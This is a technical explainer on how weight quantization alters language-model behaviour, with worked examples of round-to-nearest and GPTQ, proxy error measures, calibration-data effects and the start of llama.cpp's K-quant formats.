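# How Weight Quantization Changes a Language Model's Behaviour, and Why Layer-by-Layer Error Can Miss It

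## What quantization does to a model's weights, and how the damage is measured

Weight quantization makes a trained language model smaller by storing its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes, in fewer bits each. Developers usually release a model with 16 bits per weight. At that precision, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits each, they take up about 4 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Quantization also speeds up text generation for a single user, because a large share of the time goes into fetching weights from memory (Elhoushi and Johnson, *any4*, 2025). A typical example is Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025), a copy of a large open model that uses 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones and needs about 75% less memory and disk space.

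Four bits can represent only 16 values, so quantizing to four bits changes almost every weight. The quantized model therefore computes something slightly different from the original model, the one at its release precision. Drift is any difference in behaviour between the two on the same input. Measuring drift directly is slow, so the people who build quantization tools mostly measure how much the weights or the output of one layer changed, which is faster. Whether these measurements are reliable substitutes depends on the computation between the weights and the model's final output.

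### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Nearly all current models are transformers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the structure as an embedding, a series of blocks and an unembedding. The embedding turns each token into a vector, a list of up to tens of thousands of numbers. Each block then computes an update and adds it to the vector. Inside the block, an attention layer moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. The vector at a given depth is the hidden state. In the notation of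 Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, block $\ell$ takes the hidden state $h^{(\ell-1)}$, computes an update $u^{(\ell)}$ from it, and passes on

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + u^{(\ell)}.$$

Anything a block adds to the sum, including quantization error, stays there until a later block subtracts it.

Most of the weights are in the linear layers within the blocks. A linear layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix $W$ to give $y = Wx$. Each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and each row of $W$ contains the weights for one output. Quantization rounds the entries of these matrices. Some weights are often left unquantized. For instance, Chen and colleagues keep the model's final matrix at 16 bits.

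That final matrix, the language-model head, turns the last hidden state into logits, one score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

### Rounding eight weights

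The simplest method is round-to-nearest, in which each weight goes to the closest value that the format can store. Amboage, Monteagudo-Lago and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Post-Training Quantization Scales and Where to Find Them*, write it as

$$Q(w; s) = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s),$$

where the rounding goes to the nearest point on a fixed grid of integers and $s$ is the scale, the size of one step. For signed 4-bit integers the grid runs from −8 to 7. The usual rule for choosing the scale, "absmax", maps the largest weight in absolute value to the end of the grid.

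Among eight example weights from one row of a matrix, the largest in absolute value is −0.35. If we quantize them to the integers from −7 to 7, so that the grid is symmetric, the scale is 0.35 / 7 = 0.05.

| Weight | Weight ÷ 0.05 | Stored integer | Restored value | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.12 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.35 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.05 | +0.01 |
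| 0.21 | 4.2 | 4 | 0.20 | −0.01 |
| −0.08 | −1.6 | −2 | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.27 | 5.4 | 5 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| −0.01 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| 0.16 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.15 | −0.01 |

The file holds the eight integers and the scale. When the model runs, the software multiplies each integer by the scale to get an approximation of the original weight. Each weight changes by at most half a step, or 0.025, which is enough to round the smallest one to zero.

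Now suppose the second weight were −1.40. The scale would rise to 0.20, and the other seven weights would all round to either 0 or 0.20. Because one large value can remove most of the precision from the weights that share its scale, most formats divide the weights into short runs, called groups, and give each group its own scale. Elhoushi and Johnson report typical group sizes of 32 to 256. Some formats also store an offset, or zero point, so that the grid fits a group whose weights lie mostly on one side of zero. *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem* (Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) describes this version, which subtracts the group's minimum, divides by $(\max - \min)/(2^b - 1)$ for a $b$-bit format, and rounds.

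Scales take up storage too, so the count of bits per weight should include them. In the example, eight 4-bit integers and one 16-bit scale take 48 bits, or 6 bits per weight, which is 50% more than the integers alone. Elhoushi and Johnson calculate that in the common case, where each group of 128 weights has a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit zero point, the overhead is 32/128 = 0.25 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" model uses 4.25 bits per weight. Smaller groups improve accuracy but take more storage. The K-quants, block formats of the program llama.cpp, reduce the overhead by compressing the scales.

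### What to round, and when

Weight-only quantization leaves the numbers that flow through the network, the activations, at higher precision. Weight-and-activation quantization rounds both, which lets the hardware do its arithmetic in a cheaper format but adds a source of error. If the weights change by $\Delta W$ and the input by $\Delta x$, a layer's output changes by

$$\Delta y = \Delta W\,x + W\,\Delta x + \Delta W\,\Delta x.$$

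*A Unified Hessian-Guided Framework for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) uses this split and drops the last term as negligible because it is a product of two small errors. Weight-only quantization introduces only the first term at the layer itself. In a running model, though, the layer's input is also inexact, because the rounded weights in earlier layers produce slightly wrong hidden states.

The other choice is when to round. Post-training quantization takes a finished model and rounds it without further training, which is why anyone with a downloaded model can do it. Quantization-aware training puts the rounding inside the training process, so that the weights can adapt to it. According to Tseng, Sun and De Sa (2025), in *Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding*, this can give better models but needs far more computation. (Running the training arithmetic itself in 4 bits is more demanding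 again, since, as Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* explains, rounding errors then pile up over the training steps as well as the layers.)

Large developers now use quantization-aware training for their own releases. The model card of *Kimi K3*, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, lists 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations produced by such training. The original version of a model like this already has 4-bit weights, so any comparison has to use that version as the baseline.

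### Seven measures, in order of distance from the weights

**Weight error** is the squared distance between the original weights $W$ and the rounded weights $\hat W$. Malinovskii and colleagues divide it by the squared size of the weights:

$$t^2 = \frac{\|\hat W - W\|_F^2}{\|W\|_F^2},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ means the sum of the squares of all entries. For the eight weights above, the squared errors add up to 0.0016 and the squared weights to 0.2876, so the relative weight error is about 0.56%. Computing it takes one pass over the weights and no text at all.

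**Layer output error** brings in the inputs. Feed the row above an input that is 1 in the first and fifth positions and 0 elsewhere. The original weights give 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.04, while the rounded weights give 0.10 − 0.10 = 0, so the output has vanished. Reverse the sign of the fifth input, and both versions give exactly 0.20. The weight error is the same in both cases. For many inputs at once, collected as the columns of a matrix $X$, the measure is

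$$\|WX - \hat W X\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big((\hat W - W)\,H\,(\hat W - W)^\top\big), \qquad H = XX^\top.$$

The matrix $H$ records how strong each input is and which inputs rise and fall together. Up to a constant factor, it is the Hessian of this error, the matrix of second derivatives that determines how much each small change to the weights increases the error. If $H$ is the identity matrix, the inputs are equally strong and unrelated, and the formula reduces to weight error. *Any-Rate* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) divides the error by $\|WX\|_F^2$ so that layers of different size can be compared.

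The inputs come from calibration data, a small sample of text that the quantization program runs through the model. *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization* (2026) uses 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. Once the program has $H$ for a layer, it can score any candidate rounding without running the text through the model again. Amboage and colleagues distinguish two versions of the measure. The first feeds the same inputs to the original and rounded weights. The second compares the original layer on its original inputs with the rounded layer on inputs that earlier rounding has changed.

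When calibration data guides the rounding, the nearest value is not always the best choice for a weight. Suppose all the calibration inputs look like the input with two 1s. Rounding the fifth weight, −0.08, up to −0.05 instead of down to −0.10 gives an output of 0.05, much closer to the correct 0.04. GPTQ, a widely used method that rounds each layer to preserve its own output, similarly offsets the rounding error in one weight by changing others. But on the input with the reversed sign, where plain rounding gave the correct 0.20, the new choice gives 0.15. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) uses a layer with two inputs and one output to prove that a lower error on the calibration data can go with a higher error on a new input. A small layer output error on the calibration data is therefore evidence only about similar inputs.

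**Hidden-state error** is the difference between the quantized and original models' hidden states at a given depth, when all earlier layers are quantized too. Chen and colleagues define it as $\Delta h^{(\ell)} = \hat h^{(\ell)} - h^{(\ell)}$ and report its length, either directly or relative to the original hidden state, $\|\Delta h^{(\ell)}\| / \|h^{(\ell)}\|$. Because each block adds its update to the hidden state, the error after a block is the incoming error plus the error in that update. These two errors can point in the same or opposite directions, and measuring a single layer in isolation cannot show which. Computing hidden-state error requires running both models on the same text up to the chosen depth.

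**KL divergence** (Kullback–Leibler divergence) compares the final probabilities. If the original model gives the next token the probabilities $p$ and the quantized model gives $\hat p$, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}.$$

Suppose quantization changes a model's next-token probabilities from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The KL divergence between the two distributions is the sum of 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.109, 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ −0.086 and 0, or about 0.023. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and in practice evaluators average it over many positions in a text. Layer outputs can change without affecting it. For example, if the changes add the same amount to every logit, the probabilities stay the same.

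Measuring the damage can require a lot of storage. According to *Perplexity*, the guide to llama.cpp's measuring tool, the user first saves the original model's logits for a whole test text. The file for Wikitext-2, the standard text, takes 11 GiB for LLaMA 2 and 37 GiB for LLaMA 3, whose vocabulary is about four times as large.

**Perplexity** drops the comparison with the original model and asks how well the quantized model predicts real text. Over $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ it is

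$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \hat p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big),$$

and lower is better. It needs one run of the quantized model over the test text and no stored logits, which explains much of its popularity. But it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. In the three-token example, if the second token is the true one, perplexity at that position falls from 3.33 to 2.5, and the quantized model looks better than the original. If the first token is the true one, perplexity rises from 1.67 to 2. In a text where the first token is right eight times for every five times the second is, the gains and losses nearly cancel, and perplexity hardly moves even though the KL divergence is 0.023 at every position.

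If the true tokens followed the original model's own probabilities, the average rise in the logarithm of perplexity would equal the KL divergence, but real text doesn't follow any model's probabilities that closely. llama.cpp's guide warns about comparing perplexities between different models, especially models that split text into tokens differently. It also notes that fine-tuned models typically score worse than their base models, even when people prefer the fine-tuned models' output. Comparing a model with its own quantized copy avoids these problems.

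**Benchmark score** is usually accuracy, the share of $N$ test questions that the model answers correctly. Measuring it requires running the quantized model on hundreds or thousands of questions per test, often with long written answers. Accuracy stays the same if one right answer becomes wrong and one wrong answer becomes right. Each of these changes is a flip, and the flip rate is the share of questions whose answers flip. Counting flips also requires the original model's answers.

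**Observed behaviour** is what users see: the text the model writes, the requests it refuses, the tools it calls. No single formula measures it, so an evaluator picks a comparison, such as the share of prompts on which the two models' responses differ in some respect, generates both sets of responses, and has people or another model judge them. Small numerical changes can visibly affect behaviour because most programs choose one token at a time. If the original probabilities are (0.46, 0.44, 0.10) and the quantized ones are (0.44, 0.46, 0.10), the KL divergence is about 0.0009, roughly 26 times smaller than in the earlier example, where the top token stayed the same. Yet a program that always takes the most probable token would now choose a different one, and all the text after it would depend on that choice.

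### Why the early measures do most of the work

Most users want a quantized model whose outputs stay as close as possible to the original's. Tseng and colleagues state the goal as choosing, from all the models the format can store, the one with the lowest KL divergence from the original, and they call the exact problem intractable. Rounding each of eight weights up or down already allows 256 combinations, and a model has billions of weights. Using gradient descent to minimize the KL divergence is not simple either. Gadhikar, Grazzi and Hensman explain in *OptRot* (2025) that it takes repeated forward and backward passes through the whole model, and that the rounding function is flat nearly everywhere, so it has no useful gradient.

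An approximation is available. The KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when the weights have not moved, so for small changes to one layer it grows roughly with the square of the change:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)^\top\, G\; \mathrm{vec}(\Delta W).$$

Here $\mathrm{vec}(\Delta W)$ is the list of all weight changes in the layer and $G$ is the Hessian of the KL divergence. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $G$ has about 280 trillion entries, too many to store. The matrix $H$ for the layer output error has fewer than 17 million entries and takes only forward passes to compute. The problem also splits by row, because each output of the layer has its own row of weights. Amboage and colleagues show that the scale for each row can be chosen separately and in parallel.

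Engineers designing a new format face the same pressure. Lee and colleagues write that encoding a full model and measuring its perplexity takes hours, which is too long to repeat for every combination of settings, so they first narrow the choice by layer output error. They acknowledge that this measure doesn't account for the accumulation of errors across layers or the nonlinear steps between them.

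The question, then, is when a small value early in this list guarantees a small value later in it. For the step from weights to a single layer's output there is a firm answer. Gadhikar and colleagues prove a worst-case bound for round-to-nearest on a grid of $2^b$ levels spread evenly between $-w_{\max}$ and $w_{\max}$, the largest weight in absolute value. Written out for a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, it is

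$$\text{layer output error} \;\le\; m\,n\left(\frac{w_{\max}}{2^b-1}\right)^2 \lambda_{\max}(H),$$

with both the error and $H$ averaged over inputs. The reasoning is short. No weight moves by more than half a step, which is $w_{\max}/(2^b-1)$; there are $mn$ weights; and the largest eigenvalue of $H$, $\lambda_{\max}(H)$, is the most by which the inputs can amplify a squared weight error. Each extra bit cuts the bound by a little more than a factor of four. But it stops at the output of one layer, with every other layer still to come. Malinovskii and colleagues, before proving a link of their own under stated assumptions, wrote that the standard practice of minimising error layer by layer "currently lacks theoretical justification".

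## GPTQ: rounding each layer to preserve its own output

GPTQ rounds the weights of one layer at a time so that the layer's output on calibration data changes as little as possible. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (*GPTQ*, 2022) designed it for models with more than a hundred billion weights, where earlier methods of this kind were too slow. Some papers call it OPTQ.

GPTQ looks for weights $\hat W$ on the grid that minimise the layer output error $\|WX - \hat WX\|_F^2$, which is a separate problem for each row of $W$. If $\delta$ is the change to one row, an input $x_t$ changes that row's output by $\delta^\top x_t$, and the squared changes add up to

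$$\sum_t (\delta^\top x_t)^2 = \delta^\top H\,\delta = \sum_i H_{ii}\,\delta_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j, \qquad H = XX^\top.$$

The squared terms measure the output error from changing each weight alone. The cross terms come from inputs that vary together. If inputs $i$ and $j$ usually have the same sign, $H_{ij}$ is positive, and raising one weight while lowering the other makes the cross term negative, which reduces the total error. Round-to-nearest ignores the cross terms, while GPTQ uses the error in one weight to offset the error in another. Finding the best combination of rounded weights for a whole row is NP-hard (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Provable Post-Training Quantization*), so GPTQ looks for a good approximation.

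### From deleting weights to rounding them

GPTQ grew out of work on pruning, which makes a network smaller by deleting weights. Optimal Brain Surgeon (Hassibi and Stork, 1993) deletes the weight whose removal raises the loss least, then adjusts all the others to compensate. *Optimal Brain Compression* (Frantar, Singh and Alistarh, 2022) adapted this procedure to quantization. Its version, Optimal Brain Quantization (OBQ), rounds a weight to the nearest grid value instead of setting it to zero.

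Suppose weight $p$ has to move from $w_p$ to the grid value $q_p$, and the other weights in the row can still take any value. The best adjustment minimises $\delta^\top H\delta$ subject to $\delta_p = q_p - w_p$. A Lagrange multiplier shows that $\delta$ must be a multiple of column $p$ of $H^{-1}$, and the constraint determines which multiple:

$$\delta = \frac{q_p - w_p}{[H^{-1}]_{pp}}\,H^{-1}_{:,p}, \qquad \text{added error} = \frac{(q_p - w_p)^2}{[H^{-1}]_{pp}}.$$

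Optimal Brain Surgeon applied its formulas to the whole network's loss, where they are approximate and assume that the gradient is negligible. A single layer's output error is exactly quadratic in the weights and is zero at their original values, so the formulas are exact for it.

OBQ picks the weight whose rounding adds the least error, rounds it, adjusts the weights not yet rounded, and repeats until every weight is rounded. It takes the best step available each time, but the full sequence of steps may not be the best one.

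### An example with two weights

Take a row with weights (0.4, 0.4), a grid of whole numbers, and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two inputs are equally strong and nearly always rise and fall together. Round-to-nearest sets both weights to 0, changing each by −0.4. The weight error is therefore 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and the output error is 0.32 + 2 × 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.608.

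GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0. It then uses the formula above to raise the second weight by 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, from 0.40 to 0.76, and rounds that to 1. The weights change by (−0.4, +0.6) in total, which gives a weight error of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 and an output error of 0.52 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.088.

| Method | Rounded weights | Weight error | Layer output error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Round-to-nearest | (0, 0) | 0.32 | 0.608 |
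| GPTQ | (0, 1) | 0.52 | 0.088 |

Which result is better depends on which of the two local measures is used. GPTQ moves the weights further but cuts the output error by a factor of seven. Because the inputs are nearly equal, the output depends mostly on the sum of the weights. The original weights sum to 0.8, and GPTQ's sum of 1 is closer to that than the other result's sum of 0.

The same thing happens in real models. *Understanding the Difficulty of Low-Precision Post-Training Quantization for LLMs* (Xu, Sharify and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss of OPT-125M, a small language model, along straight lines from its original weights. GPTQ's weights were further from the original than the round-to-nearest weights, but the loss rose less steeply in their direction.

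### Rounding a full layer

OBQ quantizes the weights in each row in a different order, so it needs a separate sequence of inverse matrices for each row. Its running time grows with the number of rows times the cube of the number of columns. Quantizing an image model with 25 million weights took about an hour on one graphics processor (GPU).

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues found that the order in which weights are quantized matters little in large layers. They suspect this is because OBQ leaves the weights with the largest errors until the end, when few unquantized weights remain to compensate. GPTQ therefore quantizes the columns in the same fixed order for every row. Because the matrix $H$ depends only on the inputs, all rows can share the same inverse matrices. For a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this reduces the computation by a factor of about 4,096.

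The full procedure for one layer is:

1. Run the calibration text through the model up to this layer and compute $H = XX^\top$.
2. Add a small constant $\lambda$, the damping, to every diagonal entry of $H$. The usual value is 1% of the average diagonal entry.
3. Invert the damped matrix and compute its Cholesky factor, the lower-triangular matrix $L$ for which $LL^\top = (H+\lambda I)^{-1}$.
4. Round the first column of $W$, in all rows at once.
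5. Adjust every later column $k$ to offset the error in the column $j$ just rounded: $W_{:,k} \leftarrow W_{:,k} + (\hat W_{:,j} - W_{:,j})\,L_{kj}/L_{jj}$.
6. Move on to the next column, and repeat until the last.

GPTQ uses the Cholesky factor to avoid a buildup of arithmetic errors. After each rounding, the algorithm needs the inverse of $H$ restricted to the columns not yet rounded. OBQ gets it by updating the previous inverse, and small errors accumulate with each update. The GPTQ paper reports that in models with more than a few billion weights, this almost certainly ruins at least a few layers, because the adjustments start to push weights in the wrong direction. The Cholesky factor contains all the coefficients from the start, so GPTQ doesn't need these repeated updates. GPTQ also works through 128 columns before it updates the rest of the matrix, which saves time without changing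 the result.

Damping keeps the matrix invertible when some inputs are silent or duplicate each other. It also changes the objective, since

$$\delta^\top(H+\lambda I)\,\delta = \delta^\top H\,\delta + \lambda\|\delta\|^2.$$

The second term is the weight error, so damping mixes the two local measures. Birnick (2025), in *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization*, notes that with very strong damping, plain rounding becomes the best solution. In the two-weight example, this happens once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.6, because the second weight then rises by less than 0.1 and rounds back to 0. After other users reported that results varied with the damping, Xu and colleagues searched damping values from 0.001 to 10,000 separately for each layer.

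Many implementations now round the columns with the strongest inputs first, an option called act-order. This rounds the weights that matter most while many others can still be adjusted to compensate. Zhang and colleagues justify this order theoretically using their error bounds. In *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025) propose an order that also accounts for correlations between inputs, but they report only modest gains in accuracy.

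GPTQ works with almost any grid, including one with a separate scale for each group of weights. It can compute a group's scale when it reaches that group, using weights already adjusted for earlier columns. If it fixes all the scales in advance, an adjustment can push a weight past the end of the grid. GPTQ then has to clip the weight back to the end of the grid, which may cause a large error.

### The same algorithm in another form

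Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *QuIP*, arrived at an equivalent algorithm, LDLQ, from a different starting point. They considered all methods that round the columns in order and add to each column a linear correction based on the errors so far:

$$\hat W_k = Q\big(W_k + (W_{1:k-1} - \hat W_{1:k-1})\,a_k\big).$$

GPTQ changes the remaining weights after every step, whereas LDLQ applies the whole correction to each column when it reaches it. The coefficients $a_k$ come from the LDL decomposition $H = (U+I)D(U+I)^\top$, where $U$ is strictly upper triangular and $D$ is diagonal. In the two-weight example the only coefficient is 0.9, and the second weight becomes 0.4 + 0.9 × (0.4 − 0) = 0.76, as before. The QuIP paper proves that the two methods are equivalent and reports that the two programs gave identical outputs on a random matrix of a million weights.

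They also proved that no other choice of coefficients based on $H$ alone gives a lower worst-case or average error. With nearest rounding, the average error per row is $\mathrm{tr}(D)/12$ for LDLQ and $\mathrm{tr}(H)/12$ without the corrections, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the example, $D$ has entries 0.19 and 1, so the averages are about 0.10 and 0.17. For OPT models of up to 2.7 billion weights, $\mathrm{tr}(D)$ was at most 65% of $\mathrm{tr}(H)$, which implies that the corrections reduce the average layer output error by at least 35%.

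These results assume that weights are spread evenly between grid points and that the grid has no ends. On a finite grid, clipping can make LDLQ worse than round-to-nearest. Chee and colleagues construct a case where this happens, although they did not see it in their experiments with real models. Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues add that the newer 4-bit floating-point formats MXFP4 and NVFP4 avoid nearly all clipping because they use small groups of 32 or 16 weights and set each group's scale by its largest weight.

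In 2025 they and Birnick independently proved that GPTQ is also equivalent, except for the order of the columns, to an algorithm László Babai published in 1986 for finding a nearby point on a lattice, which is a regular grid of points. Here the lattice consists of all the outputs that rounded weights can produce on the calibration data. Rounding one weight restricts the output to a plane, and adjusting the other weights moves it to the point on that plane closest to the original output. Babai's guarantee therefore applies to GPTQ, so without clipping, the output error of a row on an integer grid is at most $\mathrm{tr}(D)/4$. In the two-weight example, this bound is about 0.30. GPTQ's error of 0.088 is within it, while round-to-nearest's error of 0.608 is about twice as large as the bound.

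### OPT-175B and BLOOM, 2022

Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues tested GPTQ on Meta's OPT-175B and the BigScience research project's BLOOM-176B, the two largest open models of the time that used all their weights for every token. They calibrated it on 128 segments of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. Each row of weights had one scale and one zero point unless the table mentions groups.

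| Version | OPT-175B, WikiText-2 perplexity | BLOOM-176B, WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, 16-bit | 8.34 | 8.11 |
| Round-to-nearest, 4-bit | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 8.37 | 8.21 |
| Round-to-nearest, 3-bit | about 7,300 | 571 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit | 8.68 | 8.64 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit, groups of 128 | 8.45 | 8.26 |
| GPTQ, 2-bit, groups of 128 | 9.58 | 9.55 |
| GPTQ, 2-bit, groups of 32 | 8.94 | 8.83 |

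Quantizing OPT-175B took 4.2 hours on a single A100 GPU, and quantizing BLOOM took 3.8 hours. The 3-bit OPT-175B needed about 63 GB of memory, so it ran on one A100 instead of five, and it generated each token about 3.25 times as fast.

At 4 bits, round-to-nearest gave OPT-175B a higher perplexity than the unquantized OPT-13B, which scored 10.13, while GPTQ barely increased its perplexity. GPTQ was less reliable on OPT-66B, where perplexity rose from 9.34 to 14.16 at 3 bits, a larger increase than for the much smaller OPT-13B. The GPTQ paper links this to a large number of dead units in OPT-66B's early layers.

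Higher perplexity did not always mean lower accuracy. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the 4-bit OPT-175B scored 76.80% and the original 75.59%, even though the quantized model's perplexity was slightly higher. The GPTQ paper noted its focus on standard accuracy measures and called for a thorough study of other effects, especially on bias.

### GPTQ in 2026

GPTQ is still widely used, most often with 4-bit weights in groups of 128. Zhang and colleagues call it the standard baseline, which nearly every new method uses for comparison. Some larger procedures also use it as their rounding step. QuIP, for example, first multiplies the weights by random orthogonal matrices to spread out large values, then rounds them with LDLQ, which is equivalent to GPTQ.

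GPTQ's advantage over plain rounding is now smaller at 4 bits. Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026), in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, tested six models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on ten tasks, using groups of 128 weights and generic calibration text. The unquantized models averaged 64.3%.

| Bits | Round-to-nearest, mean accuracy | GPTQ, mean accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
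| 4 | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 57.6% |
| 2 | 31.4% | 30.6% |

Quantizing weights in groups probably explains part of the change since 2022, because it already protects most weights from a single large value in their row. At 3 bits, several other methods beat GPTQ, and at 2 bits, both methods in the table collapsed. SignRound V2, which improves the rounding through repeated gradient updates, still reached 53.6% at 2 bits.

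With one scale per row instead of one per group, 2-bit GPTQ fails even more clearly. *LoaQ* (Lin and Wan, 2025) reports WikiText-2 perplexities of 7,151 for Qwen3-8B and over 10,000 for LLaMA 3 8B. The good 2-bit results for OPT-175B and BLOOM are therefore weak evidence of how GPTQ performs on today's smaller models or with coarser grids.

### What the objective leaves out

GPTQ's objective leaves out everything that happens after the layer. Tseng and colleagues call the layer's own output error "not a very good proxy" for the KL divergence of the whole model, because it doesn't account for how later layers respond to the change. Lin and Wan add that the objective leaves out the residual connection, where the block's update joins the hidden state, and the normalization step that follows. A change that hardly affects one layer's output may therefore have a large or small effect on the next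 token.

GPTQ takes some account of earlier layers. After quantizing a block, it runs the calibration data through the quantized version to get the inputs for the next one. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues found that this gave noticeably better results than using inputs from the original model. But GPTQ feeds the same inexact inputs $\tilde X$ to both the original weights $W$ and the quantized weights $\hat W$, and minimises $\|W\tilde X - \hat W\tilde X\|_F^2$. The target is the original weights' output on inputs that already contain errors, so nothing in the objective rewards correcting those errors. Later methods such as GPTAQ change the target to fix this, and YAQA, from Tseng and colleagues, takes the effect on the final output into account.

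The objective also gives every output channel the same importance and ignores how their errors combine. Suppose the next layer adds two outputs. Rounding errors of +0.1 and −0.1 would cancel, while two errors of +0.1 would add up to 0.2. GPTQ assigns both cases the same sum of squared errors, 0.02. In Tseng and colleagues' terms, it uses the identity matrix to describe how the outputs matter.

Multiplying the errors of important outputs by a larger constant would change the total error but not how GPTQ rounds the weights. GPTQ treats each output's row of weights as a separate problem, and scaling a row's error doesn't change which rounding minimizes it. To round better, GPTQ would need information about how errors in different outputs combine, or about which tokens each output matters most for.

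### Dependence on calibration data

The calibration data can still differ from the text that users give the model. In the two-weight example, GPTQ chose (0, 1) because the inputs had a correlation of 0.9. If new text reverses the sign of that correlation, the output error of GPTQ's weights rises from 0.088 to 0.952, while that of the round-to-nearest weights falls from 0.608 to 0.032. The two errors are equal at a correlation of 0.25. The main correlations in the calibration data therefore have to hold in users' text, though the two don't have to match exactly.

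How much the choice of calibration text matters depends on the bit-width and on how the text is changed. In the first extensive study, *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, Williams and Aletras (2023) found that task performance varied substantially with the calibration data, contrary to earlier suggestions that the choice hardly mattered. Jiang and colleagues replaced generic text with a mixture that included training documents from some of the test tasks. For GPTQ on their six smaller models, average accuracy changed by −0.07 percentage points at 4 bits and +0.23 at 3 bits, too little to distinguish from no effect. On Llama-3.1-70B at 2 bits, it rose by 2.33 points to 39.0%, recovering only a small part of the loss from the unquantized model's 72.2%.

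The language of the calibration text can matter even at 4 bits. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, quantized Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with eight calibration sets of equal size and tested the resulting models in ten languages. Replacing English text with a multilingual mixture lowered perplexity by up to 3.52 points for Llama with GPTQ. The effect was smaller for AWQ, a method that rescales weights instead of passing errors between them.

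The benchmark results were less consistent. For GPTQ on Llama, Swahili calibration gave the highest average on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another (46.2%, against 45.5% with English). It gave the lowest average on Global MMLU, which tests knowledge in several languages (44.3%, against 48.9%). The XNLI difference is close to the measurement error, but the Global MMLU difference is well outside it.

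Evaluation can hide how much a quantized model depends on its calibration text if the test text is similar. *TWLA* (2026), which introduces a different method that allows only three values per weight, reports that calibrating on WikiText-2 or C4 improves perplexity on that same collection, so low perplexity on the calibration source is weak evidence about other uses. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) finds that, for two other methods at 2 bits, the calibration mixture hardly affects question answering, but text generation improves when the mixture includes reasoning and code.

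Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *GSQ* (2026) warns that some experts may receive too little of the calibration text. If an expert receives fewer tokens than its layer has inputs, GPTQ's $H$ is not invertible, and some weight changes have no effect on the calibration outputs. Only the damping then penalizes these changes, however much they would affect the outputs on other text.

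GPTQ copies of the same model can also differ widely in perplexity. *Calibration and Transformation-Free Weight-Only LLMs Quantization via Dynamic Grouping* (2025) compares three 4-bit GPTQ versions of Llama 3.2 1B, two of them downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and reports average perplexities of 57, 140 and 237. Calibration mismatch may explain these results, but such high values could also come from faulty settings or software.

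Layer output error is not a reliable way to choose calibration text, even when the test text stays the same. Jiang and colleagues found that when the calibration mixture changed, changes in this error did not consistently track changes in task accuracy.

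## K-quants: the block formats of llama.cpp

Many people first meet quantization through llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers, with or without a graphics card. It reads models from GGUF files, which hold the weights and the metadata needed to run them. Users typically choose among a dozen or more GGUF copies of the same model, with names like Q4_K_M and Q6_K. According to *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026), contributors developed these formats through GitHub discussions and code changes rather than papers, and most advice on choosing one rests on anecdotes and perplexity.

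The K in these names marks the K-quants, a family of 2- to 6-bit weight-only formats. Unlike GPTQ, they need no calibration data. Their accuracy comes from using small blocks, fitting the scales carefully and giving some parts of the model more bits than others.

### Why the blocks come in super-blocks

Smaller blocks fit the weights more closely, but each block needs its own scale. An early llama.cpp format, Q4_0, has one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, which comes to 4.5 bits per weight. With blocks of 8 weights, the same scheme would take 6 bits per weight.

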